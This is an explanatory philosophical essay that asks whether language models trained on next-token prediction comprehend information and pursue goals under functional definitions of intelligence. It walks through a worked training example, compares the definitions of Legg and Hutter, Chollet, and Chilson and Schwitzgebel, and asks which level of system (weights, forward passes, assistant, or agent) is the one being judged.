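# Whether next-token prediction can count as comprehension and goal-directed behaviour under a functional definition of intelligence

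## What a next-token predictor does and what is being asked about it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Companies train these models first on next-token prediction, the task of guessing how existing text continues, and then in several other ways. The resulting models write software, fill in tax forms and help solve open problems in mathematics.

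People who agree on all of that still disagree about how to describe it. A common functional definition of intelligence goes by what a thing does, usually using information to achieve goals, regardless of what it is made of. Whether a language model qualifies then depends on whether it comprehends the information it handles, and whether it has goals or only behaves in ways that look goal-directed. Most answers rely on some account of how the model works internally.

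### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Keys" might be one token and a rare technical term four or five. The model then computes, for each token in the vocabulary,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability that this token comes next, given everything before it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the example "The cat sat on the". The model assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana", some to "aardvark", and so on through the whole vocabulary, and the numbers add up to 1. That full list is the model's output, not any single word.

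The computation runs through a neural network, a stack of layers of simple units. Each token enters as a long list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by fixed values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights, according to The Yale Review's essay *Jagged Intelligence*. Almost all current language models also use a mechanism called attention, which lets the numbers at one position in the text draw on the numbers at other positions. The list for "sat" starts with no information about its neighbours, but a few layers later it may indicate that a cat did the sitting.

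Activations are the numbers that the units compute while processing an input. They are specific to that input and last only as long as the computation, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next. If two people ask the same model different questions, the model uses the same weights for both but computes different activations. Anything the model learned in training must therefore be stored in the weights, while the activations show how it processes the current input.

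Separate software then picks a token from the list. It can take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the chosen token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new list. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds of this. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers. Users can often adjust a setting, the temperature, that makes unlikely tokens more or less common.

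### One prediction, with numbers

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" as a test of grammar. The subject is the plural "keys", but the singular "cabinet" comes just before the missing verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is" instead of "are".

Suppose a partly trained model gives "are" a probability of 0.7, leaves 0.3 for everything else, and the sentence in the training text does continue with "are". Training scores the prediction with a number called the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

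loss = −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36

A probability of 1 would have given a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.05 a loss of about 3, so the loss rises steeply when the model assigns the correct token a low probability.

A separate training program then changes the weights. It uses an algorithm called back-propagation to work out which weights to move, and how far. It is easiest to follow with a single weight. Say that this weight is 0.50, and that it multiplies an activation of 2 on the way into the raw score for "are". (The model turns raw scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total.) For this kind of loss, the slope with respect to the right token's score is simply its probability minus 1, here −0.3. The slope with respect to the weight is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the loss, so the program moves the weight up by the slope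 times a small step size, say 0.1:

new weight = 0.50 − 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.56

The score for "are" rises by 0.06 × 2 = 0.12. Its probability goes from 0.70 to about 0.72, and the loss drops from 0.36 to about 0.32. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once, in much smaller steps, over trillions of tokens.

Training adjusted the weight using only the word that came next in the sentence, and nobody entered a rule about subjects and verbs. Training strengthens whatever in the network raised that word's probability. That might be a crude habit of matching the verb to the nearest noun, or something that tracks which noun is the subject. On sentences like this one, training penalises the crude habit.

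The loss measures how well a model's predictions match what people write, whether or not it is true. If seven in ten such sentences continue with "are" and the rest with "were" or "hung", a model does best on average by giving "are" a probability of exactly 0.7, and its average loss never reaches zero. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise observe that this stage puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, only to find plausible continuations.

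### From base model to agent system

Training a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text is called pretraining, and the result is a base model. Millière and Buckner call it "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, a base model may well produce five more questions, because questions in its training text often came in lists.

Post-training changes the same weights further. Developers usually begin by training the model on a curated set of prompts and good replies, which teaches it the format of a conversation and still uses the prediction loss. Human workers then pick the best of several replies to the same prompt, and further training makes replies of that sort more probable. For mathematics or programming, a checker can replace the human raters. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and the checker marks three as correct, training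 raises the probability of the token sequences in those three relative to the others. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.7 on "are" estimates how likely a piece of human writing is to continue with that word. Reinforcement learning scores a whole answer by its result, regardless of wording, and the answer need not resemble any human text. After enough of this training, the 0.7 looks less like an estimate and more like a tendency to write "are". The model still outputs a distribution over next tokens, but it is hard to describe it as predicting somebody's text.

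Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to write a long internal chain of thought before they reply to the user. The mechanism is the same loop as before, with earlier tokens serving as input for later ones. The extra text lets a model solve problems that need too many sequential steps for a single pass through the network. Millière and Buckner cite studies which found that the logic of the written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. These findings are a reason not to read the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer.

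An agent system puts the model inside a program that can act on its output. Suppose a user asks for a dentist's appointment to be moved. The model outputs text in an agreed format requesting next week's calendar. The program runs the request and adds the result to the text, so the model's next tokens depend on what is in the calendar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, lists organising a calendar among the model's uses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, a product page, gives a longer-running example, describing the model Claude Fable 5 as working for days at a time, planning across stages, handing parts of the job to sub-agents and checking its own work. Both pages are advertising, but only the arrangement they describe matters here. Whereas a chatbot's output goes to a person who types a reply, an agent system's output changes files and bookings,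 and those changes affect its next input.

Training a model of late 2026 involves more than predicting web text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, which the company used partly as transcripts and captions. The material includes synthetic data generated with earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6, examples of office work that OpenAI created with experienced professionals, and some of what people typed into ChatGPT. The summary does not break down the 10 trillion tokens by these kinds. Reinforcement learning is added to this training, and the resulting model still outputs text.

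Anthropic trains its models in a similar way. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its July model, lists public web data, other datasets and synthetic data for pretraining. Post-training then aims to produce an assistant that follows the company's "constitution", a document of intended values. Paid workers help by choosing between responses and by trying to make the model misbehave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the equivalent document for Anthropic's November models and found no meaningful differences in the account of training. "Trained to predict the next word on the internet" is therefore a fair description of how such a model starts out but a poor description of the finished model.

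### The inferences in dispute

Functional comprehension means reliably using information appropriately across the situations where it matters. Suppose a model reads a lease. When asked whether the tenant may keep a dog, it finds the ban in clause 4 and the exception in clause 19 and applies both correctly. Later, while drafting a letter to the landlord, it cites the right clause without a reminder. A model that reliably does this sort of thing has functional comprehension. Whether it has any conscious experience of reading the lease is a separate question, which correct answers do not settle. A functional definition of intelligence concerns only functional comprehension, and so does the dispute here. Millière and Buckner report a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, while most philosophers and cognitive scientists think current models are unlikely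 to have any. One can agree with the philosophers and still grant that the model understood the lease in the functional sense. Someone who holds that understanding requires experience will want another word for this ability, but we can still test whether a model has it.

A language model is statistical in the sense that its weights came from fitting data and its output is a list of probabilities. Sceptics often argue that it is only statistics and therefore comprehends nothing. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing produced by fitting statistics to text could ever use information appropriately across situations. Informed people disagree about that premise. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world and of the people in it. It also quotes the AI researcher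 Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

The essay leans towards LeCun and Browning on the grounds that humans actively seek information, have bodies and care about what their actions bring about. These are real differences between humans and models, but it is not obvious that a model must be *like a human* to read a lease competently. The phrase "language alone" also does not fit GPT-6 Astra well, given the billion images. It is also a mistake to infer everything a system does from how it was trained, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy".

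A parallel argument holds that the model has no goals because it only selects its outputs by a function, meaning a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Once training stops, the same text yields the same probabilities, which seems to leave no room for aims. But a chess program also computes its moves by a fixed rule, and the easiest way to explain those moves is that they tend towards checkmate. If brains follow physical laws, something similar may be true of people. So the argument either rules out goals nearly everywhere or needs another premise. One candidate is The Yale Review's claim that a language model has no "self-generated desires or motivations". That claim is about where goals come from, and it would take a separate argument to show that a goal from outside is not a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best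 explained as promoting goals. They find the way models play simple strategic games suggestive, but not decisive.

Selecting outputs by a function is not enough to give a system a goal, although some people hold that it is. For any machine, we can define a score that is 1 for whatever the machine does and 0 for anything else, and the machine will maximise that score. By this standard, a pocket calculator has the goal of showing 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, and a broken one that shows 5 has the goal of showing 5. Because the description fits every possible behaviour, it cannot be used to distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't.

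Training rewarded accurate prediction, so one might say that the model's goal is to predict text accurately. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Dung (2024) credits language models with goal-directedness in pursuing objectives such as accurate prediction or reward. Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so the claim rests on more than the fact that a model computes a function. The cabinet example still gives a reason for caution, because a separate program calculated the loss of 0.36 and adjusted the weight, and it could do so only because it had the next word on file. When the finished model answers a user, there is no next word on file and nothing computes a loss. Any goal the model has then must be inferred from how it behaves when circumstances change. If the system booking the dentist's appointment found Tuesday full and looked for a slot on Wednesday,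 that would be some evidence of a goal.

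## Choosing a functional definition of intelligence

Even if the search for a slot on Wednesday shows that the booking system has a goal, we need a definition before we can call the system intelligent. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) cites a collection of 71 definitions. Most functional definitions centre on success at reaching goals. They differ on whose goals count, on whether a finished skill matters more than the ability to learn one, and on whether the success has to come from using information. Each difference can change whether a language model counts as intelligent.

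### Achieving goals

John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, took the functional view. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he relates intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defines it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical strength and money, so two people may be equally good at working out how to get a piano up the stairs even if only one of them can lift it. In *Basic Questions*, a web copy of part of the same text, McCarthy adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees. He also concedes that nobody yet had a solid definition that did not refer to human intelligence.

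Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first reasoning programs, were more specific about the conditions for success. In a 1976 passage that Frasca-Spada quotes in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, they measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves "stated ends" when circumstances vary and the task is difficult or complex. A script that always asks the dentist for Tuesday at ten succeeds only when that slot is free, so it has little intelligence by this measure.

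The phrase "stated ends" does not specify who states them. Elsewhere in the same paper, Newell and Simon write of behaviour appropriate to "the ends of the system" (quoted in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence*, 2007), which suggests that the ends belong to the system itself. A language model with a task in its prompt easily fits the first wording, but whether it fits the second is disputed. McCarthy's definition has a similar gap. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton objected that the definition does not settle what a goal is, or whether a thermostat has one.

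### A score over all environments

Shane Legg, who later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to make the idea exact. They condensed a range of expert definitions into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it as a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward.

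Anything that produces actions can be an agent, including a person pushing buttons. Formally, an agent is a probability distribution over the next action, given everything that has happened so far. A language model also outputs a probability distribution of this form, with tokens as the actions, so the framework does not exclude a system merely for being a next-token predictor.

The score of an agent is

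Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".
- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
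- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns full reward in the first and nothing in the others scores

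0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.5.

A generalist that earns 0.8 everywhere scores

0.8 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.7.

The generalist scores higher overall, although the specialist beats it in the simplest environment, which carries the most weight. The specialist would score even lower if its one environment were more complex. Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal point followed by 301 zeros before the first nonzero digit. They conclude that Deep Blue would rank below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions tended to bring reward.

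Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that on average rewards agents for preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses their measure at length and rejects this use of Occam's razor.

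Leases, tax forms and software projects take very long programs to describe, so under this weighting, skill with them adds almost nothing to the total. A language model's score, like a person's, would depend mainly on how it handles very simple abstract games like the one with the coins. The score would therefore be of little help in judging whether a model understands leases. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

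Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on K, and to find K for an environment we would have to show that no shorter program describes it. However long we wait, some shorter programs will still be running, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop with the right output. Legg and Hutter accept this, but they distinguish a definition from a test. For a test, they suggest approximating the score by running agents in a large sample of environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. The C-Test, an earlier relative of their measure, already used this kind of complexity to grade its items, which ask for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m).

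The choice of reference machine is also arbitrary. A program that is short in one programming language can be longer in another. Suppose that on a second machine the first environment still takes one bit but the other two take five bits each, so the weights become 0.5, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist now scores 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.45 and drops to second place, although neither system has changed. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can depend on the machine. They expect the effect to be small among highly capable agents and simple machines, but they had found no elegant way to remove it.

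### Whose goals count

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from outside the agent. They describe the agent's goal as maximising that reward, but their formula only adds up the reward that its actions bring, whatever produced those actions. A system can therefore score highly without having goals of its own. To do so, it would have to adjust its actions to different rewards in different environments. One could argue that a system that adjusts so well does have a goal, but the score alone does not establish this.

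Suppose someone records many rounds of the coin game by a player who guesses 0, 1 and 2 heads at random, and gives the record to a base model to continue. The most accurate prediction of the player's next guess gives each number a probability of one third, and guesses sampled from that prediction win a third of the time. A system that always guessed 1 would win half the rounds, because two fair coins show exactly one head half the time. Predicting this player as accurately as possible therefore doesn't lead to the best play. Reinforcement learning on the winnings would push the model towards always guessing 1, which would make it worse at predicting the record.

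Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by what it does, whatever its internal workings. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster wheels have very little in common inside, but each turns some other kind of energy into motion. Likewise, they count anything that does the work of intelligence as an intelligence, and they divide that work into prediction and steering.

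Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and there is arguably essentially one good way to grade it. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue could be scored by the probability they gave to the truth. They would then expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for reporting 80%, but 0.8 for claiming to be 100% sure, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Grading by the logarithm of the probability, as the training loss does for language models, removes that incentive. Reporting 80% gives an average loss of 0.50, while claiming 95% gives a higher loss of 0.64. Because predictors are graded by the same standard against the same reality, good ones tend to converge on the same predictions.

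Steering means bringing about some outcomes in preference to others. Systems that steer well need not converge on the same goals. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and aim at opposite results. We therefore have to know which outcomes a system is aiming for to judge how well it steers, whereas we can grade the accuracy of a prediction without knowing anyone's goals.

A pure predictor does only half of this work, because it predicts without steering, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no formula for weighing the two halves. They also doubt that a system can predict extremely well without steering. A physicist who wants to predict an experiment may have to build apparatus, notice that the magnets are too weak and change plans, and even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. This argument is persuasive for a scientist but less clearly so for a base model,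 which runs no experiments and does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Applying it to a base model would require evidence that something in that computation amounts to choosing between lines of thought.

An agent system that moves a dentist's appointment has a stronger case for counting as goal-directed, because it changes what happens in the world. The user chose the goal, but this definition doesn't require a system to choose its own. Yudkowsky and Soares count the chess program Stockfish as steering towards checkmate, although programmers fixed that aim. The Yale Review's essay sets a stricter standard by requiring "self-generated" motivations.

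Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, separate goals from intelligence. They say a system has agency if it has a goal and can make decisions towards it. A simple controller that holds a tank at a set pressure would have agency without intelligence, and a system that makes nonsensical decisions can have agency too. So a lack of goals would not count against a language model's intelligence. But their formula for intelligence includes a planning term, which measures how close the chosen actions bring the world to a desired state. For a chatbot, the user's prompt can supply that state.

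Under most of these definitions, a system's goals can come from someone else. A reader who requires the goals to be the system's own is adding a condition, and should be able to explain why the chess engine Stockfish does or doesn't meet it.

### Skill, or the ability to acquire it

All the definitions so far are based on performance. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this is the wrong thing to measure. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because the person must have learned the game. We can't make the same inference about a machine whose developers built the skill in. According to Chollet, unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data can each produce skill without intelligence. Given enough recorded play, a program could master any video game by storing past situations and copying the response to the nearest match, while hardly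 generalising.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some averaging, a task contributes roughly

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

Skill is the system's score on the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that still has to be worked out, given the starting system and the best solution to the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning the task.

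Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.3. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.9. The second had priors of 0.6 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.3. They perform equally well, but the first is three times as intelligent by this measure.

A highly skilled language model can rank low for the same reason. If it answers questions about leases after training on a vast number of legal documents, its training may have already supplied most of the solution. It would rank much higher if it worked out an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from three examples. Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of such puzzles. Each shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule and draw the answer for a new grid.

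Chollet distinguishes the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. In one of Chollet's examples, a training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. On that reading, a finished language model is only a product of intelligence. The reading is less natural for a model that can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. We could then treat the model and its prompt together as the learner, and count what training stored in the weights as priors.

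Legg and Hutter exclude computational efficiency from their definition of intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Chollet's measure concerns efficiency in using information, though, and Legg and Hutter's formula also favours agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners miss out on reward. They differ mainly over prior knowledge, which lowers a system's score in Chollet's measure but not in Legg and Hutter's.

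Other critics think Chollet's definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only skill at those puzzles. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and does not claim that it is the one true definition.

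Rosenbloom's account clarifies the dispute by distinguishing immediate intelligence, which is choosing the best actions now given one's goals and memories, from cumulative intelligence, which adds learning throughout life. A third level adds much of the rest of human mental life, including feelings and social skills. Pretraining only approximates lifelong learning because it ends before the model is put to work. A tenant who wants help with a lease today needs a model with immediate intelligence, while an employer who wonders whether a model will cope with a job that does not exist yet should care more about cumulative intelligence.

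### One scale or many

Legg and Hutter's formula places every system on a single scale. Chollet thinks there is no such absolute scale, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so we can speak of general fitness, but it is general only over the things human bodies can do. Even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet argues that human intelligence is general in the same limited way. His full formula therefore includes a value for each task, chosen by whoever does the measuring.

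Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as "the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information". There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no uncontroversial way to sort and weight them. Someone could always build a model that scores a system's intelligence at 3.56, but an equally plausible model could give a very different figure. The toy case of the specialist and the generalist showed the same problem with only three environments.

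Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few people would make. In one of their examples, researchers make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people cannot detect. They cite work from 2019 which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics took the errors as proof that the classifiers had never learned the concepts, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

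One absurd mistake therefore does not show that a language model is unintelligent, and a high IQ test score does not show that it has the broad abilities that might accompany such a score in a person. This rule is sound for judging a system overall, but it does not excuse failures at a specific task. If a model overlooks the exception in clause 19 in one lease out of ten, the tenant has a problem whatever else the model can do.

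### What "using information" adds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition requires that a system achieve its goals *through the use of information*. Legg and Hutter's formula does not require this. The difference usually doesn't matter, because a system that ignores its inputs will fail at most tasks. But Legg and Hutter describe an otherwise complicated environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so a random agent gets a perfect score there without using any information.

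Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a sensible choice turns out badly through bad luck. A man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", and the player wins each note by saying "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but this time the man shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter don't conclude that this player was more intelligent, because they want to reward the choice that was most likely to succeed given what the player knew. They rely on the sum over all environments to average out luck.

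They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and apply it to the standard objections, including Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a system that answers correctly without understanding. Understanding matters to them only so far as it affects performance. They argue that their measure already partly measures understanding, because it covers performance in every well-defined situation.

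The alternative is to treat comprehension as a separate requirement, so that a good score counts only if the system got it by using the relevant information. Sritriratanarak and Garcia fall between the two positions. They insist on "black-box" testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, so that nobody can dismiss a system for not thinking as humans do. Yet the first term of their formula measures how closely the system's internal world model matches the real world, and a black-box tester can only infer that model. Other terms cover the quality and speed of its planning and how much all of these improve with new data. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit they do not know how to measure the terms, but they still call language models "partially intelligent", on the grounds that the models show some knowledge, some planning within language and some short-term learning.

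Legg and Hutter's position is consistent, but it depends on performance in *all* environments, which no one can test. Real tests cover a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and a system can do well on those because, for example, it saw the answers in training or, in principle, because it is a gigantic look-up table. In practice, it is therefore safer to make the use of information a separate requirement. This requirement need not involve consciousness or a particular kind of mechanism. To see whether a model used clause 19, we can delete the clause or reverse its meaning and check whether the answer changes as it should.

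Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition seems the best of these for judging language models. It covers both things in dispute, using information and achieving goals, and does not need an arbitrary scale. It also does not require the goals to originate in the system, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI intelligent even though they describe its goals as imposed by its makers. Chollet's definition is better for the narrower question of how well a system learns.

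### Whether the definition lets in too much

A definition this broad covers things that people don't usually call intelligent. Frasca-Spada observes that if intelligence is appropriate, goal-directed behaviour, then plants and moths have it. McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Chollet notes that markets, companies and biological evolution all fit common definitions of intelligence, and thinks we don't call them intelligent only because they are not human-like enough. The same complaint comes up in debates over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, where *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

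The usual reply is that intelligence comes in degrees and varies in breadth. A thermostat uses one reading to control one quantity. Stockfish handles an enormous variety of positions but can only play chess. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual, and they count this as prediction in a narrow domain. On this view, it is harmless to grant all three a little intelligence.

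The definition still excludes a doorstop, which reliably keeps a door open but uses no information to do so. It also excludes a script that requests Tuesday at ten without reading the calendar, because the script doesn't use the information that matters.

I think the reply succeeds, but if even a thermostat is slightly intelligent, we learn little from being told that a language model is intelligent too. It is better to ask which goals the model can achieve, in how wide a range of situations, and how well it uses the information it has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* is right that a loose definition makes a bad threshold for AGI, but anyone who needs a threshold can set one for breadth and reliability without redefining intelligence.

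Frasca-Spada also has the opposite worry, that such a pared-down notion leaves out Shakespeare's sonnets, Donatello's statues and most of philosophy. Writing a good sonnet is a goal, so the definition does not strictly exclude it. But nobody can say in advance what would count as success, though one can for checkmate or a dentist's appointment. A functional definition still applies to such work, but human readers have to judge whether the system achieved the goal.

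## Deciding which system is being judged

By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, a system is intelligent if it can achieve goals through the use of information. But people use "language model" for several different systems, and some of them do only one of these things, or neither. Suppose that someone types, "Book me the cheapest train to York on Friday that arrives before ten." One train costs £14 and arrives at 8:40, another costs £9 and arrives at 9:35, and a third costs £6 and arrives at 10:15. The £9 train is the right choice, and at least six things might get the credit for choosing it:

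- The stored weights are a file of numbers on a disk, and they do nothing until a program loads them.
- One pass through the network turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. If the text ends "The best option arrives at 9:", the pass may give "35" a high probability.
- The sampling loop picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until there is a whole reply.
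- The trained assistant is the same loop running on weights that post-training has changed, so it answers the request instead of just continuing the text.
- The character is the helpful clerk who seems to be speaking when the reply begins "I've found you a train".
- The agent system is the assistant inside a program that can look up fares and pay for a ticket.

If a £9 ticket arrives, the agent system has succeeded, but that doesn't show that the model file on the disk understood the timetable or that there is a clerk who wanted to help.

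### Four levels of system

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, treat every claim about machine understanding as a claim that some system understands some target. They distinguish four levels for specifying the system. The human parallels in the table are theirs, and the last column applies the levels to the train.

| Level | What it covers | Human parallel | Question about the train |
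|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A type of technology, such as language models in general | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? | Can language models understand timetables? |
| Trained system | One particular system after training, with its weights frozen | Do graduates of a particular language school understand English? | Does this model understand timetables? |
| Embedded system | A trained system that can draw on tools, the internet or a person's instructions as it runs | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand logic? | Does this model understand timetables when it can look up fares and the user can correct it? |
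| Distributed system | The trained system and its resources, taken as one unit | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? | Do the model, the booking software and the user understand timetables between them? |

A "base system" here is a whole class of technology, whereas a base model is one network after pretraining. Claims about the whole class are the hardest to support. One model's purchase, whether it is the £6 ticket or the right one, doesn't show that all language models can read timetables or that none can.

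Embedded and distributed systems can have the same parts. Suppose the agent system picks the £6 train, the user replies "That gets in too late", and the system then picks the £9 train. The model and the user got the right answer together, but the model alone showed only that it could use a correction. A company that counted this as the model's success would overstate what the model can do.

Chen and colleagues add that many products that look like one trained system send different queries to different models. When a company doesn't disclose this, outsiders may have to judge the product as a whole. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their four levels are exhaustive. Neither a single pass through the network nor the character has its own level, though much of the philosophical dispute is about these two.

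### Weights, passes and the loop

Idle weights are a poor candidate for comprehension, because functional comprehension means using information and idle weights don't use any. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises three further reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives for not identifying a model with whatever we talk to. He argues that a model is an abstract mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, that it doesn't change over a conversation, and that even when it runs, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits it.

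We say that a sleeping translator understands French because the translator will use it again after waking up, and we could say in the same spirit that a stored model understands timetables. But the translator has everything needed to wake up and translate, whereas the model file needs a computer and a program that it doesn't contain. The file is more like a complete record of how the translator's brain is wired. The weights still matter a great deal, because they determine which abilities the running system will have. If two models run on the same hardware with the same software and only one picks the £9 train, the difference is in the weights.

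A single pass uses information but produces only one list of probabilities. A booking takes hundreds of passes, and people disagree about how closely they are connected. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch at length on this question. Birch points out that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process successive steps of the same conversation. He argues that only the text of the conversation connects these steps, so the companion who seems to be present throughout is an illusion.

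Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes share much more than the text. The attention mechanism stores numbers for every token at every layer, and later passes use them. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the pass at token 101 has 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and activations representing "rabbit" appeared before it wrote the line's first word.

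They also ran a small experiment on another open model, Qwen 3 32B. They gave it a conversation in which the assistant had drifted into claiming to be conscious, then asked it "who are you?" ten times. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they shifted the stored numbers for the assistant's earlier turns by about 15% in one direction, leaving the text unchanged, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

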